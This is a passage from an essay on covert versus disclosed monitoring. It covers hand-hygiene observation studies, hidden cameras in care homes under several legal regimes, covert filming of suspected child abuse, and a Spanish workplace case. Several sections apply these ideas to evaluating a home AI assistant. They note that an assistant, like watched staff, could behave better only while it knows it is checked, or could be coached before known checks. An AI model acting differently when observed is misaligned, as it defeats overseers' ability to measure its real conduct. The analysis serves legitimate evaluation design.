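In the German study *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, Rahe, Exner and Kruse (2026) used Wi-Fi dispensers to count hand disinfection in an intensive care unit for six weeks. On ten mornings, a student openly observed two of the rooms. Between 7 and 8 a.m., staff disinfected their hands 2.56 times per patient on those mornings and 1.37 times on others. The rate rose when the observation began and returned to its usual level as soon as it ended. In *Out of sight, out of mind*, Vaisman, Bannerman and Matelski (2020) also found that the effect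 of observation on hospital wards was short-lived, and that it varied with the time and the auditor's location.

Rahe and colleagues then tried to remove the effect from the student's figure of 70% compliance. They estimated that staff used the dispensers 24% less when nobody was observing:

70% × (1 − 0.24) = 53%

This correction is uncertain. The reported averages for the whole observation period, 3.9 uses per patient per hour with an observer and 2.6 without, imply a fall of a third, which would put everyday compliance at about 47%. Both calculations assume that staff had as many opportunities to clean their hands on days with an observer as on days without one. The correction would also depend on the observer, since a well-known hygiene specialist had consistently recorded compliance of 80–85% on the same unit.

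### Covert observation that staff may notice

Some measurements that researchers call covert are partly disclosed. Livshiz-Riven, Azulay and colleagues (2022), in *The long-term impact of immediate verbal feedback of hand hygiene compliance*, watched staff in an Israeli intensive care unit by closed-circuit television. Compliance on camera was about 42% in both 2017 and 2019–2020. Between those periods, open observers recorded about 64%. The study describes the camera observation as covert, but all the staff knew that someone might be checking their hand hygiene by camera, though not when. The cameras kept no recording.

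The open and camera observations took place in different periods, so other changes on the unit may explain part of the gap. Still, staff knew about the cameras and apparently did not behave all year as they did in front of a visible observer. Partial disclosure, in which people know they are observed but not when, may therefore preserve much of the benefit of secret observation, although the study had no fully secret measurement for comparison.

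During the open sessions, an infection control nurse gave some staff immediate personal feedback that emphasized sterile technique. When the researchers returned to the cameras, staff cleaned their hands before sterile procedures 52% of the time, up from 13%, but compliance before touching a patient fell from 55% to 33%. The staff may have shifted their effort toward what the nurse had stressed, much as the agent in the two-task model works on whichever task pays. The evidence is weak because the first comparison involves only 85 opportunities and the COVID-19 pandemic began during the last phase.

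*Comparison of overtly and covertly observed hand antisepsis adherence* (Zand, Sanaei and colleagues, 2025) found no significant difference between open and covert observation in nine intensive care units in Shiraz, Iran. Compliance was 58% under open observation and 60% under covert observation. Zand and colleagues did not match the samples, but the figures for nurses alone were also close, at 62% and 64%. They suggest that the staff had become used to frequent observation or had noticed the covert observers.

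They conclude that both methods are suitable, but two methods can agree because they share an error. The covert observers were nurses on the units, so they rated colleagues, as the Taipei ambassadors did. If staff had also recognised them as observers, the covert figure could have been too high for the same reasons as the open one.

### Correcting staff or estimating what they usually do

Guidance for American hospitals recommends secret and open observation for different purposes. Glowicz, Landon and colleagues (2023), in *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, advise hospitals not to use open observation to determine compliance during routine care, because staff behave differently when they know they are being watched, which biases the result. They recommend open observation for high-risk procedures, such as inserting a tube into a large vein, where the observer can correct a lapse immediately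 and make sure everyone complies.

A covert observer cannot easily correct staff. If she tells a doctor to clean his hands, she may reveal what she is doing, and if she says nothing, the patient bears the risk. In Taipei, Pan and colleagues solved part of this problem by separating the roles. Open observers taught and corrected staff, while students covertly measured compliance and the investigators passed their findings on to managers. The students found that nurses were doing badly in the first quarter, which prompted feedback. The nurses then improved, according to both the students and the infection control nurses, but the doctors did not.

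Glowicz and colleagues warn that staff may come to recognise covert observers, so this method can become less effective over time, much as a hidden software test does. They suggest random, confidential schedules, sessions of up to 15 minutes, and observers the staff do not know. They classify remote video as open observation, because staff and patients should know about the cameras.

Continuous monitoring can improve conduct for much longer than a visit from an observer. Staats, Dai and colleagues studied 71 hospital units whose staff wore badges that recorded when they used a dispenser (*Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring*). UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing* reports that use rose from 28 to 46 times per bed per day when tracking began. It peaked in the 20th month and after three years had fallen to about its level in the first month of tracking,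 which was still well above the level before tracking.

Some units later stopped tracking individuals but kept counting how often dispensers were used. In those units, use fell to 28 times per bed per day, from 35 before the study. Staats and colleagues suggest that monitoring had displaced the staff's own motivation. If so, a hospital that starts open monitoring and later stops it may leave patients worse off than if it had never started.

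Electronic counts still need checking. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 10% of the relevant studies in one review gave data on the accuracy of electronic systems. A dispenser can record each press, but cannot by itself detect whether the person was about to touch a patient. Direct observation therefore remains the standard method, although experts have not agreed on how to measure how much it changes behaviour.

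### Why the results do not carry over directly to wellbeing

A nurse who cleans her hands only because the hospital is watching still protects the patient. Open observation might likewise improve how the home assistant or a paid carer behaves. But a woman who reports a good week only because the company is watching is no happier, so improved answers from her would not be a benefit in themselves.

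The company also could not correct her questionnaire score for reactivity by subtracting 24 points. Even for hand washing, the gap ranged from nothing in Shiraz to 50 points between the ambassadors' and students' figures in Taipei. Her answers could also err in either direction, since she might hide her loneliness from the company but exaggerate it to get more visits from her daughter. No device counts loneliness as a dispenser counts hand disinfection, so the company would have no independent record for estimating the error.

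The studies also differ in the permission they had for secret observation. In the Kaohsiung study, an ethics board approved the research and the covert observers signed consent forms, but Wu and colleagues mention no consent from the staff being watched. For *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic*, an ethics committee expressly waived individual consent for unannounced observation. Such waivers are easier to defend when the behaviour is a professional duty that protects patients, and when the records don't identify the staff observed, as in the study by Pan and colleagues.

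The case for telling staff about monitoring is stronger when a system tracks individuals. *Fostering hand disinfections in medical facilities* (Russow, Cap and Põder, 2026) describes a German hospital whose staff wear badges that display their daily number of disinfections. Staff can see their own records, but their colleagues and managers cannot. Russow and colleagues argue that staff should know what the system records and who has access to it, and that employers should negotiate its use with employee representatives. German works councils, which represent employees, have a legal right to take part in decisions about introducing such monitoring.

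A company scoring an assistant on one woman's wellbeing could not rely on anonymous group totals, because it would need her own answers and sleep record. She also has no professional duty to sleep well or feel cheerful, and no works council to negotiate for her.

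## Hidden cameras in care homes: the rules in England, Texas, Minnesota and Ireland

Hospitals that secretly counted hand washing were observing their own staff at work. A hidden camera in a care home bedroom records staff too, but it also records the resident while she sleeps, washes and dresses. Suppose a resident has bruises on her arms and suspects the night carer. A camera inside her bedside clock could show what happens, provided the carer doesn't know about it. The law where she lives affects whether her family may also hide the camera from the home's managers, her roommate, or the resident herself.

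| Place | Who may be unaware of the camera | Whose permission it needs | How long it may stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Staff, and the home's managers if a family installs it | The resident's, or a decision in her best interests if she cannot decide | A short time |
| Texas | Staff, managers and the state regulator | No set procedure while the camera is covert | Until somebody discovers it |
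| Minnesota | Staff and managers | The resident's and any roommate's, in writing | 14 days |
| Ireland | No specific statute | In a private home, the householder or the person receiving care decides, within data protection law | No set period |

### England: a pressing reason and a short time

The Care Quality Commission, England's care inspectorate, says in *Using surveillance in your care service* (updated August 2025) that homes will usually need to use cameras openly and inform everyone affected. Hidden cameras or microphones are likely to be appropriate only in rare circumstances, when a home has a pressing reason and plans to use them for a short time, for example to investigate a specific allegation. A home would struggle to meet that standard if it only wanted to know how its staff usually behave, which is what the covert observers of hand washing were trying to find out.

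The Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 restricts covert surveillance by public bodies, including the inspectorate. Surveillance is covert if it is carried out in a way designed to keep people unaware that it is or may be taking place. A hidden device in somebody's living quarters counts as intrusive surveillance, which only a few bodies, such as the police and the intelligence services, can authorise. The inspectorate is not one of them, so it cannot tell or permit a family or a home to hide a camera in a bedroom. The Act does not itself forbid a family or a private company to hide one, but they have to consider data protection law, other people's privacy and the contract with the home.

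The restriction matters because inspections can miss abuse. The inspectorate visited Whorlton Hall, a hospital for people with learning disabilities, seven times between 2015 and 2019 without identifying the abuse that an undercover BBC reporter later filmed. The psychologist Glynis Murphy, who reviewed those inspections, recommended in 2020 that the inspectorate develop guidelines for when to gather evidence through open or covert surveillance, according to Medical Independent's *HIQA not planning covert surveillance despite UK expert report*.

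Families can hide cameras too. The Care Quality Commission advises them to raise their concern with the home first and to check its policy, because a hidden camera might break their contract. They should also get the resident's permission, and a lack of objection does not count as permission. They should explain to her who will see the recordings and write down what they have agreed with her.

If staff remove the camera, they must return it undamaged. According to the Care Quality Commission's *Surveillance equipment placed by people in your care or their relatives*, the home must keep giving the resident the same standard of care even if installing the camera broke a contract, and it should look into what worried the family.

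The inspectorate treats surveillance as part of residents' care when a home uses it to keep them safe or monitor their wellbeing. The Information Commissioner's Office separately regulates the recordings as personal data. A care home that used an AI assistant's microphone to monitor how a resident was feeling would probably have to satisfy both regulators.

### Residents who cannot decide for themselves

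Many care home residents have dementia, and some cannot give permission for a camera. The Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it, or communicate a choice. A resident who can no longer manage her savings may still understand that a camera would film her in bed. The guide *CCTV in care homes* points out that if she does, nobody else can override her wishes.

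If the resident cannot decide for herself, the person who decides for her must act in her best interests, taking account of her past and present wishes and starting with the least restrictive option. A sensor mat or more frequent checks might be enough if the family is worried about falls at night, but a mat will not help if they suspect that a carer hits her. Her daughter can consent for her only with a legal power, such as a lasting power of attorney for health and welfare. Without one, the decision-maker should still normally consult the daughter.

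According to the guide, the inspectorate warns that a best-interests decision may not be enough to justify filming intimate care, such as washing or toileting. The family or the home may then need a ruling from the Court of Protection, which decides such matters for people who lack capacity.

HCPA, a care providers' association, advises in *Updated guidance on CCTV surveillance cameras in care settings* that a home installing its own cameras needs a separate capacity assessment and best-interests decision for each resident who cannot consent. The home cannot make one decision for a whole dementia unit. The Care Quality Commission also looks for written evidence that nobody will suffer for refusing consent, and for regular checks on whether the surveillance is still necessary.

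### Relatives want cameras more than residents do

English law rightly distinguishes a resident's wishes from her family's. In October 2014, the inspectorate's board considered a paper on surveillance that cited research in which 90% of families but fewer than half of residents supported cameras. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Care watchdog board to consider final report on use of surveillance*, Rachael Dodgson, who wrote the paper, concluded that people with the capacity to consent are generally not in favour.

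Judging by how closely the numbers match, the figures probably come from a survey by HC-One, a chain of British care homes. It found that 87% of relatives, 63% of staff and 47% of residents supported surveillance, according to The Conversation's *Why CCTV in care homes could cause more harm than good*. If those percentages held for 100 pairs of one resident and one relative, the relative would support cameras and the resident would not in at least 40 pairs (87 − 47), so a home that let relatives answer for residents would often get residents' views wrong.

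More than 12,000 people took part, and 68% of them favoured visible cameras, according to *Care home staff supports the use of CCTV, report reveals*, a page from the camera seller CCTV Surveillance. Among residents, who would have to live with the cameras, 47% were in favour. But Dodgson's conclusion is a little strong, since 47% is close to half and some of the other residents may have been undecided. The survey also asked about visible cameras that residents could choose to have. A resident who dislikes having a camera on her wall might still want a hidden one if she had unexplained bruises.

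There is little evidence on whether cameras improve care. A literature review for the English inspectorate reached no definitive conclusion about when to use surveillance, so the inspectorate decided neither to encourage nor to discourage it. Davidson, McCartan and Best (2020) found 25 relevant studies for *A Review of the International Evidence*, but very few had tested whether cameras in care homes work. They judged the evidence insufficient to support using cameras there.

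Davidson and colleagues also describe three British scandals in which cameras recorded how staff behaved. In each case, staff or relatives had raised concerns before anyone looked at the footage, although at one hospital, Muckamore Abbey, the recordings then revealed further problems. This suggests that cameras are more useful for checking a suspicion than for raising one, partly because somebody has to watch the recordings, and one camera running day and night for two weeks produces 336 hours of video.

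### Texas: a public notice about hidden cameras

Texas has had a law on covert cameras in nursing homes since 2001. *Covert Use of Electronic Monitoring Device; Liability of Department or Institution* (2001), a section of the Texas Health and Safety Code, defines monitoring as covert if the device is not open and obvious and if neither the resident nor anyone who placed or uses it has informed the home and the state regulator. If a resident's daughter tells both the home and the regulator about a camera hidden in a clock, the camera is no longer covert in law, even if the night carer doesn't know about it.

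In Texas, a home may not discharge a resident because she, or someone acting for her, is monitoring covertly. The Texas Administrative Code allows a penalty of $500 for each violation. If the home discovers the camera, recording has to stop until the resident meets the rules for *authorized electronic monitoring*, which is done openly. She must file a request, get any roommate's consent, and post a conspicuous notice at her door. The home may also require the camera to be in plain view.

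The Texas Health and Safety Code's *Notice at Entrance to Institution* (2001) also requires every nursing home to post a notice at its main entrance, whether or not any resident uses a camera. The administrative code sets the wording. The notice warns that some residents' rooms may have electronic monitoring and adds, "Monitoring may not be open and obvious in all cases."

This law requires partial disclosure. Staff and visitors learn that hidden cameras are possible, but not whether the home contains any, which rooms they are in or when they record. The notice might improve care even in rooms without a camera, because a carer cannot tell which rooms those are. However, it is identical in every home, so she learns nothing from it about her own workplace. If years pass and nobody finds a camera, she may start to ignore the notice. Staff in the Israeli intensive care unit knew about cameras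 in general but still behaved differently in front of a visible observer.

In England, surveillance is covert under the 2000 Act only if it is designed to keep people unaware that it may be taking place. Anyone who has read the Texas notice knows that surveillance may be taking place, so the same clock could be covert under Texas law but arguably not under the English definition.

Texas protects a resident's consent less when the camera is covert. Under the Texas Health and Safety Code's *Authorized Electronic Monitoring* (2023), if a resident has capacity, nobody else can request authorized monitoring for her, even with a power of attorney. If her doctor finds that she lacks capacity, the administrative code lists who may act for her, starting with the person named in her medical power of attorney and then her spouse. Texas has no equivalent procedure for covert monitoring.

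Texas relies partly on the threat of a lawsuit. On admission, every new resident, or someone acting for her, signs the Texas Department of Human Services form *Information Regarding Authorized Electronic Monitoring*. It warns that a person who places a device may be liable for violating someone else's privacy. A person who agrees to covert placement, or goes along with it, waives her own privacy right in the recording. A resident or roommate who never knew about the camera has not waived that right and might be able to sue if she finds out about it.

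Texas does not limit how long a camera can stay hidden, but it discourages families from collecting evidence for months while abuse continues. The law treats a person who monitors on a resident's behalf as having seen each recording within 14 days after it was made. If the recording shows abuse, that person must report it, and failing to do so is a crime.

### Minnesota: 14 days before telling the home

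Minnesota requires consent from the start and limits the secrecy. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Electronic Monitoring in Certain Facilities*, a resident may normally start recording only after she has signed a consent form and given it to the home. She may wait up to 14 days before telling the home if one of three conditions applies:

- She reasonably fears that the home will retaliate against her.
- She wrote to the home about the concern that made her want a camera, and it did not send a timely written reply.
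- She has already reported that concern to the police or the state's adult abuse reporting centre.

The Minnesota Department of Health's *Resident Electronic Monitoring Consent Forms and Instructions* sets out what she has to do:

1. She completes and signs the consent form. It identifies the device, lists who will see the recordings and records any limits she wants, such as no filming while she dresses. Anyone who shares her room also signs a form.
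2. She signs the part about the 14-day exception and sends a copy to the Office of Ombudsman for Long-Term Care, which advocates for residents. She keeps the original.
3. She records for up to 14 days. If she is relying on fear of retaliation and the camera shows suspected maltreatment, she must report it to the police or the reporting centre.
4. If she wants to continue, she gives the original form to the home by the 15th day.

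If she starts on 1 March, the home must have the form by 15 March. The statute requires her to send the ombudsman's copy in a "timely" way, and the State of Minnesota's *Electronic Monitoring* advises her to send it before she starts recording. The ombudsman should therefore know about the camera throughout, whereas in Texas only the family may know.

The copy also helps protect the camera. If staff find the camera during the 14 days, the home can give the ombudsman its make and model number. If the resident has signed her permission, the ombudsman will confirm that she filed a form and what type of device she placed. Without her permission, the ombudsman will not confirm this, and the home may disable the camera.

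Fourteen days is long enough to record frequent mistreatment but may not be long enough for rare mistreatment. If a carer handles the resident roughly on one day in ten, at random, the chance of recording it at least once is

1 − 0.9¹⁴ = 77%

If the rough handling happens on only one day in thirty, the chance is 38%. The camera can stay after the 15th day, but the home then knows about it. If the rough handling stopped then, the carer might have changed her behaviour because of the camera, as hospital staff did around open observers. Or the home might have moved her to another floor. Recordings from one bedroom would not show which had happened.

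Individual carers may remain unaware of a camera for longer than their managers. The law requires a general sign about monitoring at the home's entrances but, unlike Texas law, does not require a notice at the resident's own door. If an employer proposes to discipline a carer because of a recording, the law gives her access to it so that she can defend herself.

### Roommates and representatives

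In Minnesota, a roommate must agree in writing before any recording begins, even during the 14 days when the home does not know about the camera. The roommate can set conditions, such as a ban on sound recording, and can withdraw consent at any time. If the roommate refuses, the home must make a reasonable attempt to accommodate the resident who wants the camera, which it can do by offering that resident a place in another shared room. A resident who chooses a private room instead has to pay for it.

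If a new roommate moves in, the resident must turn the camera off until the newcomer has consented in writing. The state's own form misleadingly directs the resident to send that consent to the ombudsman for the rest of the 14 days, which would keep the camera secret from the home. The statute requires her to submit the signed form to the home when a new roommate arrives, which ends the secrecy early. A resident who follows the state's form may so break the statute unknowingly.

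Roommates in Texas have similar rights over authorized monitoring. They can insist that the camera point away from them or record no sound. They cannot set these conditions on a camera they haven't been told about.

Minnesota allows a representative to consent for a resident only if her medical professional decides that she cannot understand what monitoring is and what it could lead to. The first choice of representative is a court-appointed guardian, then her health care agent, then a person she has designated in writing who does not work for the home. Somebody must still ask the resident whether she wants monitoring. The representative has to explain what the device is, what limits she can set, who may see the recordings and that she can refuse all recording. The representative cannot consent if the resident refuses, even by shaking her head.

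In Minnesota, a resident can still veto a camera after she has lost the capacity to consent. The veto gives little protection to a woman whose dementia is so severe that she does not react when asked, because her representative's signature is enough unless she objects. In an English best-interests decision, a resident's refusal would carry weight but would not automatically settle the matter.

### Ireland: pressure on families who disclose their cameras

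In 2026 The Journal reported several disputes between Irish families and the Health Service Executive (HSE), which runs the country's public health service, over cameras in homes where relatives were receiving care. One woman installed cameras in her 84-year-old aunt's house after an attempted break-in and told the HSE at the time. The cameras later recorded what she says was a home carer assaulting her aunt. The HSE asked her to sign an agreement to remove the cameras and linked the request to continued care. She refused, and the care continued.

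The HSE had already lost a court case on the subject. In 2018 it took a family to the High Court after they told it they had installed cameras in case their mother, who had advanced dementia, fell. It had also threatened to withdraw her care. The court awarded the family their costs, and the judge saw no problem with recording a carer's work if the work was of a high standard.

In a less clear case, a woman put a camera in the bedroom of her sister, who has an intellectual disability, because their father, who has dementia, was going in at night and trying to sleep in the bed. She says her sister understood why the camera was there, and that she had arranged for her sister to change clothes elsewhere. A social worker told her to remove the camera because it invaded her sister's privacy. This objection is stronger than an objection to filming a carer at work, because a bedroom camera intrudes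 more on the person who sleeps there than on a visiting carer. But the woman says the social worker offered no other way to keep her sister safe.

Some of these families came under pressure because they had disclosed their cameras. Hiding the cameras would have avoided the dispute, at least until someone found them. When families are expected to disclose monitoring but aren't protected if they do, they have a reason to keep it secret. Texas and Minnesota reduce this problem by forbidding homes to discharge residents for monitoring, and Minnesota also lets residents briefly delay disclosure if they reasonably fear retaliation.

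Ireland has no statute on filming older people at home. The Health Service Executive (HSE) told The Journal that it has no national policy and that the householder or the person receiving care decides whether to film, subject to data protection law. An Act signed in July 2026, but not yet in force, will let the Health Information and Quality Authority (HIQA), which already inspects nursing homes, regulate home care. HIQA has not issued guidance on cameras in nursing home bedrooms or private homes.

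In Ireland, a new Mental Health Commission code will require approved mental health centres to declare which bedrooms and bathrooms have cameras, and why. The code does not cover nursing homes in general, although the Irish Examiner's *Residential care services will have to declare where CCTV is being used* (2026) begins by describing it as applying to all residential care services. From 1 January 2027 the centres will also have to assess the impact of any new monitoring technology before they introduce it. The code covers devices that track vital signs and cameras that use machine learning, so it would probably apply to systems like Oxevision, which English psychiatric wards use to monitor patients in their bedrooms.

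The Data Protection Commission published separate guidance for nursing homes in August 2026. The guidance advises against cameras in places where people expect more privacy, including bedrooms, and sets an extremely high threshold for justifying them there.

Ireland's regulator, HIQA, was not planning covert surveillance of its own when Medical Independent reported on Murphy's recommendation, but it has relied on secret filming by others. In 2025 the broadcaster RTÉ aired covert footage from two nursing homes that raised concerns about rough treatment, neglect and falsified records. In July 2026 the High Court ordered RTÉ to give HIQA all of its footage (The Irish Times, *RTÉ directed to provide covert footage from nursing homes documentary*, 2026). The judge found the order proportionate to the aim of helping the regulator investigate. European human rights law also applies a proportionality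 test to secret filming itself.

The falsified records help to explain why a regulator would want such footage. A home's records are a disclosed channel, and staff who know that inspectors read them can improve the records instead of the care. But RTÉ filmed for a television programme, and under the order a regulator will now examine unbroadcast material, including any footage of residents.

### An AI in the carer's place

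A resident in Minnesota can sign a consent form for a camera that is kept secret from her carers. She chooses to keep it secret, and she can tell them whenever she likes.

The home assistant could be in the carer's position, and the company that runs it in the care home's. The woman might agree to a weekly telephone interview about how she is doing, with an outside office keeping a record of her consent, without the assistant being given any information about it. If the company knew when an interview was coming, it could change the assistant's instructions, just as a manager could warn a carer. An independent evaluator might therefore want to keep the dates from the company too. This protection is not available if the company does the scoring itself.

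Some limits on secrecy protect the carer. Minnesota's right of reply, for instance, matters because a carer can lose her job over a recording. An assistant has no job or known privacy to lose, so an evaluator could keep it unaware for much longer than 14 days. This would not justify a hidden video camera in the woman's living room because, unlike an interview, the camera would also film her daughter, her friends and any paid carers.

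English guidance requires a pressing reason for secrecy, and Minnesota's exception depends on fear, an unanswered complaint or an earlier report. A company that wants a routine monthly score has none of these. Its best argument is that the woman has agreed and the measurement is hidden only from a machine, but that argument fails if the company hides the measurement from her too.

The comparison is weaker because the camera is harder to hide from the assistant than from a night carer. A night carer may see a resident for only a few minutes at a time, so the resident can probably avoid mentioning the clock for two weeks, but the woman talks to the assistant all day. Minnesota's ombudsman accepts consent forms by email, and if the woman asked the assistant to send hers, it would learn about the camera before any recording began. A camera on her home network might also appear in a list of devices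 that the assistant can read. If her memory is poor, she might ask the assistant what the new clock is for.

She could avoid some of this by posting a paper form and taking the interviewer's calls on a telephone the assistant cannot access. But she would still have to be careful about what she said at home, and if she found this tiring or upsetting, measuring her wellbeing would lower it.

A notice like the one in Texas would place less of a burden on her. The company could tell the assistant from the start that somebody may check on the woman in ways it will not know about. If she then mentioned that someone sometimes rings to ask how she is, the assistant would learn what kind of check it was. She could not reveal the date of the next call if she had agreed not to be told it.

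## Secret filming on suspicion: parents in hospital and cashiers in Spain

An English care home needs a pressing reason to hide a camera, such as a specific allegation. Doctors at the Royal Brompton Hospital in London, and later at North Staffordshire Hospital, thought they had such a reason because they suspected that parents were causing some babies to repeatedly stop breathing, turn blue or go limp. Between 1986 and 1994 they secretly filmed 39 children aged 2 to 44 months. *Covert Video Recordings of Life-threatening Child Abuse* (Southall, Plunkett and colleagues, 1997) reports that the filming revealed abuse in 33 cases.

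### How the hospitals filmed

Thirty-two other hospitals had referred 37 of the 39 children. In almost every case, social workers, police and doctors met before filming and agreed that no other method could confirm or rule out abuse and keep the child safe in the long term.

The parent stayed with the child in a hospital cubicle. Staff told the parent that instruments would record the child's breathing, heartbeat and blood oxygen until another attack occurred, and encouraged the parent to care for the child as if at home. They did not mention the four cameras and the microphone in the ceiling. The instruments were a disclosed channel, and the cameras were a covert one, hidden from the parent but known to the ward staff, social services and local police.

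In North Staffordshire, two trained nurses watched the screens from a nearby office. If they saw an attack, they paged a nurse on the ward, and if she did not respond within 10 seconds, they went in themselves. They could let a parent block a child's airway for at most 25 seconds. The doctors wanted this delay because a court would need clear evidence, and they considered it safe because earlier recordings had shown signs of oxygen shortage in the brain only after 60 to 70 seconds.

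The cameras recorded suffocation in 30 cases, and courts later convicted the people responsible. In the other three cases, one mother broke her baby's arm, another tried to poison her child with disinfectant, and a third hit her child and invented symptoms.

### Parents who seemed caring in front of staff

Open observation would probably have missed most of this. One parent switched from suffocating a child to cuddling him when a nurse came in. Another was affectionate in front of nurses but showed little interest in the child when the two were alone. Parents also interfered with the monitoring they knew about. One turned off a monitor, and another bit through a monitor's cable.

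The doctors had tried a less secretive method on three other children, separating them from the suspected parent to see whether the attacks stopped. In court, expert witnesses argued that the children had suddenly grown out of the problem.

Secret filming can also help an innocent parent. One 20-month-old had seven fractures of different ages, and the cameras showed the mother treating the child lovingly. Suspicion fell on the father, whom the cameras had hardly filmed alone, and the child later lived with the mother. RCEMLearning's *Covert Video Surveillance*, a teaching page for emergency doctors, notes that filming may prevent children from being separated from innocent parents.

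### What 33 out of 39 measures

The figure shows how often filming confirmed a suspicion that several agencies already considered serious, not the rate of abuse among parents, or even among parents whose babies stop breathing. Over the same period, other doctors referred 252 children to the unit after episodes that had required resuscitation, and it filmed only when it had reason to suspect abuse. Even the 252 were not typical because, as Southall and colleagues acknowledge, hospitals almost certainly sent the unit more suspicious cases once it was known for filming.

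A survey they cite found 128 cases of fabricated or induced illness that had reached a child protection conference in Britain and Ireland over two years, or about one child in 200,000 each year. That is surely an undercount, but even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, a hospital that filmed families at random would have to watch about 2,000 to include one case. The doctors filmed 39 on suspicion and found 33 cases.

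The comparison group was 46 children whose attacks had natural causes, 37 respiratory and nine epileptic. Doctors had established this from recordings of breathing and other body signals, not from secret filming, so the group cannot be used to estimate how often an observer would mistake innocent behaviour for abuse. Some warning signs were more common in the filmed children's histories. Parents or staff had reported bleeding from the nose or mouth in 11 of the 38 filmed children who had suffered attacks, but in none of the comparison children. Twelve of the filmed children's 41 siblings had died suddenly and unexpectedly, compared with one of 52 siblings in the comparison group. Four parents later admitted suffocating eight of the twelve.

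In six cases the cameras recorded no abuse, but one of these mothers admitted two years later that she had suffocated her child. A court found that another had killed her three previous babies. A third, whom a member of a pressure group had telephoned to warn about the filming, admitted inventing attacks. Half of the recordings lasted 29 hours or less, so a recording without abuse was weak evidence that a child was safe.

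### Research, treatment or police work

Evans (1995), in *The investigation of life-threatening child abuse and Munchausen syndrome by proxy*, argued that the North Staffordshire hospital should have sought approval for the filming from its research ethics committee. The team said the filming was clinical work and so did not need approval. Evans replied that the team's papers also tested the hypothesis that a particular pattern in a child's breathing and other body signals could reveal suffocation without video. Each filmed case added data to that test, and he thought a doctor with an interest in the results should not decide whether the work needed independent review.

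Evans also objected that the filming was detective work. The doctors were not looking for a disease in the child, and he thought whoever treats a patient should not also gather evidence of a crime.

Southall and Samuels (1995), in *Some ethical issues surrounding covert video surveillance*, answered that they had sent their protocol to the committee, which had agreed that the filming was no longer research because they had already documented life-threatening abuse in 16 children. They accepted that the police ought to do the filming, but the Staffordshire force, unlike London's, had refused. Evans (1996), in *Covert video surveillance*, complained that their reply did not address his main argument, which was about how much research the work involved.

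The reply rebuts the charge that the team never approached the committee. But a committee can declare a project outside its remit without weighing the project's risks. The 1997 paper also looks much like research, since it has a comparison group and statistical tests, although doctors can also learn from the records of ordinary treatment.

### Letting harm begin in order to record it

A more troubling objection is that the team created the opportunity for each attack. Evans quotes one of the team's earlier papers, which reported that parents were more likely to block a child's airway after close nursing had temporarily kept them from demonstrating the child's "symptoms". If so, the hospital arrangements may have prompted some attacks. Southall and colleagues insist that all the abuse would have happened anyway, and point out that some of these parents had already suffocated other children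 at home. Nobody filmed the families at home, so the recordings cannot show how often attacks would have happened there.

The need for proof also allowed some abuse to continue. Southall and colleagues believed that courts would not protect a child on evidence of lesser abuse, such as slapping, so observers did not always step in. In one case the team had decided to intervene only if the mother seemed violent enough to cause an injury, and she broke her three-month-old baby's arm. The team then told observers to act sooner. In another case, the log records a father holding his hand over his six-week-old son's mouth for 25 seconds on the second day. Filming continued, and he did it again four days later.

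Shinebourne (1996), in *Covert video surveillance and the principle of double effect*, defended the filming. The principle usually holds that an act with a foreseen bad effect can be permissible if the person intends only the good effect, does not use the harm as a means to it, and has a weighty enough reason. The 25-second rule is hard to reconcile with the second condition, because the observers needed an attack to last long enough to prove what it was. In the observers' defence, the parents inflicted the harm, and without proof a court might have sent the child home to worse harm. Four of the filmed children already had lasting brain damage or needed drugs for seizures because of earlier suffocation.

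Covert filming can also damage trust. British child protection guidance at the time asked professionals to be as open and honest with families as possible. Southall and colleagues reply that partnership works only when it is genuine, and that deceitful parents exploit it. But innocent parents also relied on the hospital's incomplete account of what it was recording. If parents came to expect hidden cameras, some might hesitate to bring in a sick baby. Nobody measured this effect, but by 1997 hostile media coverage had stopped the filming at North Staffordshire.

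### Who may film in Britain now

The British government published national guidance on fabricated illness in 2002, in response to an official report on research at the North Staffordshire hospital. According to Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, the guidance covered secret filming and referred to the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, which also governs covert surveillance by public bodies in care homes.

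Today, doctors would not normally run such an operation themselves. The General Medical Council's *Making and using visual and audio recordings of patients* permits covert recording only when there is no other way to get information needed to investigate or prosecute a serious crime or to protect someone from serious harm. A doctor must first seek legal authorisation, and in most circumstances the police should do the recording. The Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health's *Perplexing Presentations (PP) / Fabricated or Induced Illness (FII) in Children* is stricter, reserving covert video for very rare cases, with several agencies involved in the decision and the police in charge. Local procedures such as Durham SCP's *Fabricated or Induced Illness*, revised in May 2026, still provide for covert filming, but only if a meeting of the agencies finds it justified.

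This division of labour answers part of Evans's objection, because the doctor who treats the child no longer collects the evidence or decides alone. The dilemma about when to interrupt an attack remains.

### Visible and hidden cameras in a supermarket

Employers also film people secretly on suspicion, usually to protect property. In 2009 the manager of a supermarket near Barcelona noticed that stock was disappearing, with losses of about €82,000 over five months. On 15 June he installed visible cameras at the entrances and exits and hidden ones above the checkouts. He told staff that he suspected theft and had installed the visible cameras, but he didn't tell them or their representatives about the hidden ones.

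Within days, the hidden cameras recorded cashiers scanning goods and then cancelling the sale so that customers and colleagues could leave without paying. The supermarket dismissed 14 employees. Five of them, three cashiers and two sales assistants, challenged their dismissals, arguing that the filming had violated their privacy. Spanish law required employers to tell people about such cameras beforehand, but the Spanish courts upheld the dismissals.

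The case went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg as *López Ribalda and Others v. Spain* (2019). In January 2018 a chamber of seven judges found that Spain had failed to protect the employees' right to private life, by six votes to one according to Bregiannis and Chatzinikolaou (2019). The chamber objected that the filming had no time limit and covered everyone at the tills all day. It thought the supermarket could have protected itself while giving staff at least a general notice.

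In October 2019 the court's Grand Chamber reversed this by 14 votes to 3. It asked whether the Spanish courts had weighed the competing interests reasonably, which national courts have some discretion in doing. It did not rule that employers may generally film in secret.

The Grand Chamber accepted that the hidden cameras affected the employees' private life, even in a shop open to the public. One reason was that the supermarket had told staff about the cameras at the doors, so they could reasonably expect that it would not film them elsewhere without telling them. A notice that lists only some channels can mislead people more than a vague one. The public notice in Texas nursing homes, by contrast, warns that some monitoring may be hidden.

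### Six criteria for proportionality

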